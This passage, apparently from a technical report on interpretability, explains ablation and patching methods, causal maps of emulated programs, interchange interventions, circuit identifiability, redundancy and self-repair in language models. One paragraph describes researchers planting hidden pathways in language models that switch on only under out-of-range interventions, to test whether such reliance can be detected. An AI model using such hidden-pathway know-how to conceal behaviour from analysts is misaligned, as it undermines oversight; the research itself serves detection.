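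The effect of zeroing massive activations also varies widely between models. It destroys LLaMA-2-7B's performance but hardly affects Falcon-2-11B's, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models it would damage.

Image models show a similar pattern. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) examines register tokens, which are extra tokens that these networks process alongside the image. Zeroing them makes the network seem to depend on their content. Three other kinds of replacement showed that, on standard tests, the network needs plausible values in these tokens, but they don't have to come from the image being processed.

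The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments on six tasks with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### States the system never reaches

The main objection to all these methods is that a replacement can create a state the system never reaches on its own. The measured effect is then exact, but it isn't the effect researchers wanted to measure.

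This has already happened in the sprite program. The sprite starts in column 3 and only moves right, so x can never be 0, 1 or 2. Occluding x with 0 is still harmless because the drawing rule treats all columns alike. But suppose a programmer had added a rule that shows an error colour, 99, in pixel 3 whenever x is below 3. The rule would never run during normal play, but occluding x with 0 would trigger it and have an effect of 40 − 99 = −59 on pixel 3. An experimenter might mistake this for information about how the program draws sprites.

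Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing happens when the replacement adds false information, so that the network responds as if it had received a different input, or one unlike anything in its training data. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network relied on the component's information about the input.

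A false state can also make components look more sufficient for a prediction than they are. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified small sets of components that seemed to drive particular predictions of a language model, and tested them in two ways. Overwriting the set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resample ablation. Keeping the set and overwriting everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, but only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. According to Oskin, most of what the model computes at a given position pushes against the predicted token. Zeroing the rest of the network removes this opposition, so the prediction can survive even if the chosen components are not enough to produce it.

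Makou and colleagues found a disagreement between ablation methods that is harder to interpret. They extracted the parts of five language models that copy a sequence of words, once using common words and once using rare words, and tested whether each part worked best on words of the frequency used to extract it. With resample ablation, all five models showed a statistically significant advantage of about 2 to 3 percentage points. The advantage vanished with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that it came from the resampled values, not from specialisation. However, zeroing most of the network's connections reduced the accuracy of the three larger models to below 0.4%, so the zero-ablation test could hardly have detected an advantage in those models.

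### Resampling from recorded runs

Using only replacement values that have occurred in real runs rules out x = 0 in the sprite program, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic state, because the new value also has to fit with the values left unchanged. In the earlier example of a game that keeps a copy of the player's position, writing a recorded position into only one of the two bytes makes them inconsistent, which never happens in normal play.

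In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem is very general. Suppose a network has two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Copying the first activation from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. For every shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes, enough swaps will produce an unnatural state, even though every number in it came from a real run.

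Grant and colleagues point out that many of these states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. They call a departure "pernicious" when it switches on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, like the error rule in the sprite program. The intervention may then produce the answer the researcher predicted, but through the wrong mechanism.

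Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether anyone could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushes the activations past their natural limits. Liu and Chen could then switch a pathway off to see whether a successful intervention had relied on it. Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones was not much help in detecting this reliance. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in all four models.

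A better test was to repeat the intervention while keeping later units within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer. If the answer then disappears, it depended on activity outside that range. The test was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen also ran the test on the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring for ordinary experiments, although the test could have missed unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only for a search method deliberately kept away from the activations most likely to contain the real information.

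### Matched inputs and optimal constants

The replacement can fit its surroundings better if it comes from an input nearly identical to the original, such as the sentence about Mary and John with only the names changed. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and consider it the best of the earlier methods when a suitable input exists.

Such inputs are often difficult to construct. Someone has to decide which information to remove for each new task, and more general behaviours may have no natural pair of prompts. The replacement also contains whatever the two prompts share, so the test can't show whether the network used that shared information.

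Images raise the same difficulty. Removing the wings from a photograph of a bird means filling the gap with something, which may be unusual input for the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this by using artificial data, where the same example can be produced without the part in question, but its results therefore concern artificial data.

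Li and Janson propose "optimal ablation", which replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage on average over a set of inputs. They argue that because a constant contains no information about the current input, any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

For the random player from the previous section, replacing the value of x after three steps with 0 always makes the screen wrong. Replacing it with a value from another random run makes the screen wrong 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time. The best constants are the two most likely columns, 4 and 5, each of which makes the screen wrong 62.5% of the time. The mean, 4.5, isn't a column, though rounding it either way happens to give one of the best constants.

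Li and Janson tested their method on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing caused most of the damage that the standard methods measured. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also closer to counterfactual ablation's than the other three methods' rankings were, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

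Optimal ablation measures how much the network uses information about the current input, so it ignores any constants the network relies on. For example, the best constant for the colour c is 40, which does no damage, so the method would count c as unimportant. The best constant also depends on the chosen inputs and the definition of damage, and the researcher has to search for it separately for each component.

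This constant may also be a value the network would never compute. Liu and Chen found that methods that search for a successful intervention tended to find the planted pathways. Optimal ablation also searches for a replacement that gives a desired output, so it may have the same problem.

### Changing a value gradually

All of these methods compare the original value with a replacement and can miss what happens in between. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a network that guesses people's ages from photographs. As a young person's hair turns from brown to grey, the network may guess a higher age. When the hair turns white, the guess may fall again, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown hair with white hair could show no effect.

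Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change a property in small steps, and they average the size of the change in a network's output per step. In one test, they trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, and two others on pictures in which fur colour strongly predicted the animal. As they changed the fur colour, the two biased networks switched their answers and the ordinary one did not.

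Penzel and Denzler's average score distinguished the ordinary network from the biased ones much less clearly than the sequence of answers did. It was 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for each biased one. Random variation can also raise the score, so they shuffle the order of the steps and check whether the real order gives an unusually high result. The method changes only the input image, and its results depend on the editing model changing only the intended property.

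Gradual changes are much simpler in an emulator, where an experimenter can set a byte to each of its 256 values in turn and record the output. In the sprite program, pixel 3 is 40 when x is 3 and 0 for every other value of x, which no single replacement could reveal.

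## Building a causal map, and what it leaves unexplained

A single exact effect describes one change in one run. To learn more about a system, experimenters can repeat the measurement for many values and collect the results in a causal map, a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each output. They fill in the table with a sweep, restoring the same saved state and rerunning the system for every value and replacement they want to test.

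Here is a small causal map of the sprite program. The joystick is at rest unless the intervention moves it, and the experimenter reads the screen after one step.

| Intervention | Effect on pixel 0 | Effect on pixel 3 | Effect on pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| c = 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| j = 1 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

Each row takes one run, however many columns the table has, because the experimenter can read every output from the same run. The columns can also include internal values. For example, a column for the value of x after one step would have nonzero entries only in the rows for x and j.

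### Counting the runs

The number of runs with an intervention is the number of values, times the number of replacements for each, times the number of starting states. An experimenter sweeping the Atari's 128 bytes of memory might try four replacements for each byte (0, 255, the original value plus one, and a value from another run) or all 255 alternatives.

| Replacements per byte | Starting states | Runs with an intervention |
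|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 512 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 512,000 |
| 255 | 1 | 32,640 |
| 255 | 1,000 | 32,640,000 |

Each starting state also needs an original run and an unchanged replay.

Even the largest of these sweeps is feasible for such a small machine. One of Maier and colleagues' emulators can run about 3.1 million steps of Pong per second on a single GPU, so 32,640,000 runs of 60 steps each would take about ten and a half minutes. Storing the results would be harder. A picture has 33,600 pixels, so saving one per step, at one byte per pixel, would take about 66 terabytes. It's more practical to decide in advance which outputs to keep.

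The starting states should come from different parts of the game. A byte that holds a monster's health has no effect in a scene without the monster, and a thousand consecutive frames might all come from such a scene.

Neural networks have many more values to test, so researchers must be more selective. *FlyHack* replaces 604 connections in its model of fly vision, one at a time. It treats three kinds of replacement as separate causal questions, in effect making three maps.

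All of these sweeps change one value at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete causal account would require intervening on every combination of components, because their effects don't simply add up. With one replacement for each of 128 bytes, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if each run lasted only one step, the GPU would need more than 10²⁴ years to test them all.

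### Choosing the horizon

Some values have no effect on the output for a long time. Suppose we add to the sprite program a byte L that holds the player's lives and starts at 3. When the sprite moves past column 7, it returns to column 0 and L falls by 1. When L reaches 0, the game ends and the screen stays dark. If the player pushes the joystick at every step, the sprite moves past column 7 at steps 5, 13 and 21, so the original game ends at step 21.

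| Value written into L at the start | Steps at which the screen differs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 20 |
| 2 | 13 to 20 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 21 to 28 |

An experimenter who read the screen at step 4 would find no effect for any of these values. They would find none at step 30 either, because by then the game is over in every run. If the player left the joystick at rest, L would have no effect at any step, because the player would never lose a life.

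One run gives a reading at every horizon, so recording several horizons doesn't require more runs. Comparing the full states of the two runs also helps. If the states become identical, they stay identical, because the system is deterministic and the inputs are the same. Every later effect is then zero, so the experimenter can stop early. At step 4 in this example, the screens match but L still holds a different value, so an effect could still appear.

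At long horizons, there can be too many differences instead of too few. Programs contain branches, where a test decides which instructions run next. The check for L = 0 is a branch, and writing 1 into L changes its result at step 5, which changes the next 16 frames. In a real game, a branch might decide whether a missile hits an enemy. If a hit becomes a miss, the enemy survives, the score is lower, and the recorded joystick movements may no longer suit the situation. A few seconds later, almost every frame may differ from the original, whichever byte the experimenter changed, so the number of different pixels shows only that the two runs have diverged.

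A small delay can make every frame different. If we write 2 into x at the start, the sprite is one column behind, and from step 1 onwards each screen matches the original screen from one step earlier. The player would hardly notice, but a frame-by-frame comparison would show a difference at every step until the original game had ended and the delayed one had caught up. It's often more useful to record the first step at which the outputs differ, and what differs there.

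### Choosing the output

The choice of output also affects which values seem important. The next table shows three scores for each of four interventions on the sprite program, using the screen immediately after each write.

| Intervention | Pixels changed | Effect on total brightness | Effect on the sprite's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 39 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
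| c = 0 | 1 | 40 | no visible sprite |

Total brightness misses x completely, because the effects of 40 and −40 cancel out. The number of changed pixels is the same whether the sprite moves one column or three, and whether its colour changes slightly or it disappears. The sprite's column is the best measure of movement, but an experimenter can use it only if they already know the screen contains a sprite.

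The same problem arises on the Atari. Changing the background colour might alter most of the picture without affecting play, while changing the number of lives might alter only a few pixels until the game ends. The score is closer to what a player cares about, but it doesn't show an effect until someone scores, and overwriting the bytes that store the score trivially changes it.

Another option is to record whether a specific event happens, such as the player losing a life within the next 60 steps. This remains meaningful after the two runs diverge, because it ignores differences that don't matter to the question. However, a yes-or-no result doesn't show near misses. Experimenters should choose the measure before they see the map, because otherwise it's easy to find one that makes a favourite byte look important.

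### What a zero proves

If a replay with nothing changed matches the original run exactly, a nonzero entry proves that the value can affect the output, but a zero shows only that this replacement didn't change this output from this starting state, with these inputs and at this horizon.

A value might still matter even if replacing it doesn't change the measured output. The program might treat the original and the replacement alike, or overwrite the replacement before reading it. The effect might appear later or on another output, or another part of the system might compensate for the change.

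For a very small program, testing every state can prove that a value never matters. The original sprite program, without lives, has 256³ × 2 = 33,554,432 combinations of x, c, u and j. An experimenter could run one step from each and check that u never changes the screen or the next values of x and c. This would prove that u never affects the screen, however many steps the program runs, because a change in u could reach a later screen only by first changing x or c. The Atari's memory alone has 256¹²⁸ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is too many to test, so the experimenter would have to analyse the program's code instead.

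### A lesion map of the Atari's processor

Jonas and Kording recorded the activity of the Atari processor's transistors and also intervened on each of the 3,510 transistors in turn. To imitate a lesion, or damage to part of a brain, they clamped the transistor's input to a single replacement value, high, so that the transistor stayed on for the whole run. They measured whether the machine got far enough to draw the first frame of the game.

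They repeated the sweep for Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran only 1,000 processor cycles per second and had no working joystick, so nobody was playing these games. The results therefore concern only whether each game could start.

| Games that failed to draw a frame | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
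| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one, which makes no difference to the argument.

The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple functions, such as adding two bits, that aren't specific to any game. A game fails without a certain transistor only because its code relies on that transistor's function to start. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", the kind of result Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

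An electrical engineer would describe the processor as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction and decodes it into signals that switch on other parts of the chip, such as the registers and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The lesion map contains the correct effect for every transistor but shows none of this organisation.

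Disabling a whole register or adder might give results that are easier to interpret than disabling single transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging larger parts, such as the entire graphics chip, could separate broad functions. But they argue that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it, whatever the size of the part.

Another reply is that three games are too few. With three games and a yes-or-no output, a transistor can show only 2³ = 8 patterns of results, and 89% of the transistors fall into just two of them. Jonas and Kording themselves say that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter also controlled what code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. Twenty short programs of this kind would allow over a million patterns. If damaging a transistor spoiled only the programs that add,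 that transistor would probably be part of the adder or something closely connected to it.

The sweep also used only one replacement value. A transistor that is always on while a game starts would show no effect when forced on, even if forcing it off would stop the game from starting. Testing more programs, outputs and replacement values would have produced a much better map.

Even with a better map, someone would have to recognise that a group of transistors was an adder. Jonas and Kording point out that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They think testing the right hypothesis would be fairly easy, but worry that the number of possible hypotheses about a brain is enormous.

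### Testing a hypothesis with interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, because they can read all of its weights. But they lack a simpler description that people can understand, and a way to check it.

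The check works as follows:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a small causal model with named intermediate variables.
2. Match each variable with a group of neurons that supposedly plays the same role.
3. Choose two inputs, a "base" and a "source", and record the network's activations on the source.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
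5. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the matching neurons' activations from the source run.
6. Compare the two outputs.

This is an interchange intervention. It's a form of activation patching in which the researcher predicts the result in advance.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two intermediate variables. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second does (Y2), then checks whether Y1 and Y2 are equal.

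| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with Y2 from the source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | true | true |

Both ordinary runs give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" when Y2 comes from the source, so the network couldn't match this prediction just by repeating its output from either run.

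Geiger and colleagues designed a network to pass this test. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons, four for Y1 and four for Y2. Copying the values of the four Y2 neurons from the source run changes the output to "true", as predicted. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each variable can be tested with 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source. Taking Y1 and Y2 from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network produces the predicted output in all of these tests.

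Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure "interchange intervention accuracy", the proportion of tests in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. This number needs a baseline. In the shapes example, a pair matches in one third of inputs, so Y2 has the same value in the base and the source in 5/9 of the tests. In those tests, swapping Y2 leaves the algorithm's output unchanged. A network that solved the task without using the chosen neurons would therefore still score 56%.

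An interchange intervention would also show that the three-number adding network from the first section does not work in two stages. If it did, then with 1, 2 and 3 as the base and 4, 5 and 6 as the source, copying in the source's first sum, 4 + 5 = 9, would change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

The same approach could work on the Atari's processor. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of transistors is the adder. In one run it adds 2 and 3, and in another it adds 4 and 5. If the researcher is right, copying the signals on its output wires from the second run into the first should make the program continue as if 2 + 3 were 9. If the researcher lesioned the group instead, they could predict only that something would go wrong, which also happens after lesioning any of the other 1,560 or so transistors that every game needs.

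In trained networks, a variable often isn't stored in a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the shapes task from examples, where inspecting the weights doesn't show whether it uses the algorithm. By searching for a way to rotate the activations, which expresses the same values along new axes, they found a rotation under which the network matched the algorithm.

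### Inputs nobody has tested

An intervention measures an exact effect only for the run in which it is carried out. Predicting what will happen on other inputs requires an extra assumption, however many runs the map contains.

Three versions of the sprite program could differ only in what happens when the sprite would move past column 7. It disappears in the first, returns to column 0 in the second, and stops in the third. If no run or intervention in a sweep tests that move, all three programs produce the same map. One more run, with x = 7 and the joystick pushed, would distinguish them, but the experimenter has to think of it, and a large network has far more unusual situations than anyone could list.

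Joshi and colleagues describe several cases where this has caused problems. For example, researchers have edited a language model to change a fact, but the edit stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt. Sets of components that seemed to explain a behaviour have also failed on new kinds of input.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method supported. The team judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so the study is evidence of a risk of misunderstanding but doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

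They also say that it is mostly impossible to verify what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody made. This seems too pessimistic for a network that can be replayed exactly, because the researcher can make the intervention and observe the result. The claim is more reasonable for interventions on a concept such as honesty, since someone first has to establish which activations represent it.

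### More than one explanation can fit

Even if every relevant input has been tested, the results may fit several explanations. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence could single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a component's effect can be identifiable even when the claim that it is *the* location of a mechanism is not.

In the paper's example, an input X is either 0 or 1. The system copies X into two internal values, A and B, and the output Y is 1 if either is 1. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit, the set of parts thought to produce the behaviour, by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output is still correct.

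| Proposed circuit | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Correct for both inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | no |
| A only | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | yes |

Three circuits pass. Preferring the smallest one doesn't settle the matter, because A and B play identical roles.

Further interventions settle it. If X = 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real system outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both. More generally, adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit all the results perfectly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining explanations.

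In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in small networks that had learned simple logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Even under interchange interventions, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Larger networks might be less ambiguous, but nobody can list all their candidate explanations to check.

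Another source of ambiguity is how researchers match an algorithm's variables with a network's activations. Most allow only linear maps, such as the rotation in the shapes example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched with any algorithm. A perfect match would then reveal nothing about the network, intuitively because a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself.

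Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear way. It reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable like this. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for language models, but a network may still be using an algorithm even if researchers find no linear match.

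Researchers can guard against some of these mistakes by repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Interventions on a random network have exact effects too, so large effects alone aren't evidence that training produced a mechanism. *Dead Salmons* applies this control to probes instead of interventions. In every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could distinguish positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights.

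Some researchers argue that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it's useful, but whether it's useful depends on its purpose. In the example with A and B, the circuit with only A is good enough to predict the output of normal runs. But a researcher who relied on it to switch off the output by setting A to 0 would fail whenever X was 1, because B would still set Y to 1.

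## Redundancy, interaction and indirect paths

A sweep that changes one value at a time can mislead even if it measures every effect exactly. If either of two values is enough to produce the output, removing only one may not change it. A change can also reach the output along two paths whose effects cancel. To find such cases, an experimenter has to change several values in the same run, or change one while holding others fixed.

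### Three gates

A logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. With two inputs, OR returns 1 if at least one is 1, AND only if both are, and XOR if exactly one is. Suppose the inputs, a and b, both start at 1, and the replacement value is 0.

| Gate | Original output | Effect of a = 0 | Effect of b = 0 | Effect of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
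| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. It is zero if the effects are additive. When both inputs of an OR start at 1, changing one at a time has no effect on the output, exactly as it would for two unused inputs. For AND with the same starting values, the single effects sum to a drop of 2, although the output can only fall by 1. For XOR, changing either input turns the output on, but changing both leaves it off.

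The pattern depends on the starting state as well as the gate. If both inputs start at 0 and the replacement is 1, each single effect for OR is −1. AND has single effects of 0 and a joint effect of −1, so its inputs now look unused when replaced one at a time.

The OR gate's output also hides partial effects. The gate outputs 1 when a + b is at least 1, so either change lowers the sum from 2 to 1 without affecting the output. An experimenter who could read the sum would see the effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a real example from models that answer questions about pictures, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 attention heads together often changed the answer. In 85.5% of the examples where it did, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. But ablating single heads reduced the original answer's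 lead in logits by 0.2 to 1.7, so a researcher who recorded logits would have noticed their effects.

### Testing combinations

A joint intervention replaces several values in the same run. Testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n values is impractical for both the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and the Atari's 128 bytes.

Testing every pair takes much less computation, since there are only n(n − 1)/2 of them. The Atari's 128 bytes form 8,128 pairs. Trying every combination of the 255 alternative values for each byte in a pair would take about 529 million runs from one starting state. The GPU emulator in the previous section could finish these in just under three hours at 60 steps per run.

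Testing pairs can miss redundancy in larger groups, however. If an OR gate has three inputs that all start at 1, setting one or two of them to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting all three to 0 changes it from 1 to 0.

Testing some pairs can also help predict the results of others. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a model to predict the results of interventions on an artificial network with a known structure. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error on untested interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model identified redundant components well but did not reliably identify components that work only in combination.

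*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for backups with less computation. The researcher removes a set of components already known to matter and measures the effect of every other component before and after the removal. In the OR gate, b has an effect of 0 while a is in place and 1 once a is removed. The method takes two runs per candidate, plus two shared by all candidates.

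The change in a candidate's effect has an exact meaning. Let e(S) be the effect of replacing every value in the set S. The interaction among three values is

I(a, b, c) = e(abc) − e(ab) − e(ac) − e(bc) + e(a) + e(b) + e(c).

Gong and colleagues prove that removing a and b changes the effect of c by I(a, c) + I(b, c) + I(a, b, c). In the three-input OR gate, these terms are 0, 0 and 1. The method therefore detects interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set, but it can't separate them. The researcher also has to choose the right set to remove.

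They also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and single effect. No score computed only from these three quantities, including a gradient-based one, can distinguish them.

### Shapley values

Researchers often want one score per component that takes combinations into account. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group among its members, is a common choice. The researcher replaces the values one after another, credits each with the change in the output when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order:

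Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [e(S and i) − e(S)],

where S is the set of values that come before i in the order. For the OR gate, there are two orders:

| Order of removal | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always sum to the effect of replacing all the inputs, which is 1 for OR. This fixes the main problem with the single effects for OR, which sum to 0. But each input also scores 0.5 for AND, because the first replacement produces the whole effect and each input comes first in half the orders. For XOR, the first replacement has an effect of −1 and the second has an effect of 1, so both inputs average 0, the same score as an unused value. Shapley values divide the joint effect fairly, but they don't show whether the inputs can substitute for each other or work together. Computing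 them exactly requires the effects of all 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs, so researchers usually average over a random sample of orders.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) instead gives each pair of components separate scores for redundancy and for synergy, meaning an effect that the two have together but neither has alone. It applies these scores to the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both help to detect that a name appears twice, and "S-inhibition" heads use this information to stop the model from predicting the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads were mostly redundant with each other (0.226, with no synergy). Induction heads and S-inhibition heads were almost purely synergistic (0.383, with redundancy of 0.003). Three heads that were almost missed when heads were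 patched one at a time had substantial synergy with others.

### Total and direct effects

Redundancy hides an effect because another value can do the same work. An effect can also disappear because a change sets off a second change that cancels it. Suppose

y = a + b and b = −a.

If a = 3, then b = −3 and y = 0. Replacing a with 0 also changes b to 0, so y is still 0. The total effect, which includes every consequence of the change, is 0 − 0 = 0.

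To find the direct effect, the experimenter replaces a with 0 but holds b at −3. Then y = 0 − 3 = −3, so the direct effect is 0 − (−3) = 3. To find the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves a at 3 and sets b to 0, the value it would have taken after the change. Then y = 3, so the indirect effect is 0 − 3 = −3. The two effects add up to the total here because y is a sum, but they need not in general. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) avoids this problem by defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect.

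In an emulator, the experimenter can measure a direct effect by recording b at every step of the original run and writing those recorded values back during the run with the intervention. In a neural network, researchers use path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves everything else it receives alone. For a sender A and a receiver C, the procedure is:

1. Run the network normally and store every activation.
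2. Choose a replacement for A's output, usually from a run on another prompt.
3. Recompute C alone, using the replacement for A and the stored values for its other inputs.
4. Run the network again with this new value for C, and let everything after C compute as usual.

The third step is easy in transformers because each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later components read. The researcher can subtract A's old output from the copy that C reads and add the replacement. Doing this where the model converts the final residual stream into logits gives A's direct effect on the output.

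*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that ordinary patching can give the same results whether A affects C only through B or also affects it directly. Path patching distinguishes the two cases because it changes only the direct connection.

### What counts as a cause

The OR gate is also an old problem in the philosophy of causation, where it's called overdetermination. A simple test of whether a caused the output is whether the output would have been different without a. For OR it would have been the same without a, and also the same without b, so the output seems to have no cause.

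Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause", in its 2005 version, repairs the test by letting other variables change too. Roughly, a = 1 is an actual cause of y = 1 if

- both a = 1 and y = 1 hold in the original run;
- there is some setting of other variables in which changing a changes y, and in which restoring a restores y = 1, even if any of the other variables also return to their original values;
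- no part of the proposed cause is superfluous.

For OR, we can set b to 0. The output then equals a. When a is 1, the output is 1 whether b stays at 0 or returns to 1. So a = 1 is an actual cause, and by the same argument so is b = 1.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the experimenter may hold other variables only at their original values. With b held at 1, changing a leaves the OR gate's output at 1, and the same is true with the inputs swapped. Neither input is therefore a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, and each input is part of it. The gate's behavior under every intervention is the same in both versions, which differ only in what counts as a cause.

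In the example y = a + b, the stricter test is the same as measuring the direct effect. Changing a while holding b at its original value of −3 changes y, so a = 3 is a cause of y = 0 even though its total effect is zero. The same test works for a backup that stays off until the main component fails. Holding the backup off shows that the main component was responsible.

### Self-repair in language models

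McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models partly compensate for ablations. They measured the direct and total effects of each layer of Chinchilla 7B on the logit of the model's preferred answer to 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also harm the later layers that rely on it.

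Two changes explained the difference. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. It also weakened the effect of some late MLP layers, which process each token separately and normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be necessary for self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads they found in GPT-2.

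Gong and colleagues give a clear example of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads help to write the correct name, and its logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on removing the right heads. They also ablated the name movers while holding fixed the original outputs of the heads their method had found. The lead then fell sharply, which is strong evidence that those heads had been compensating.

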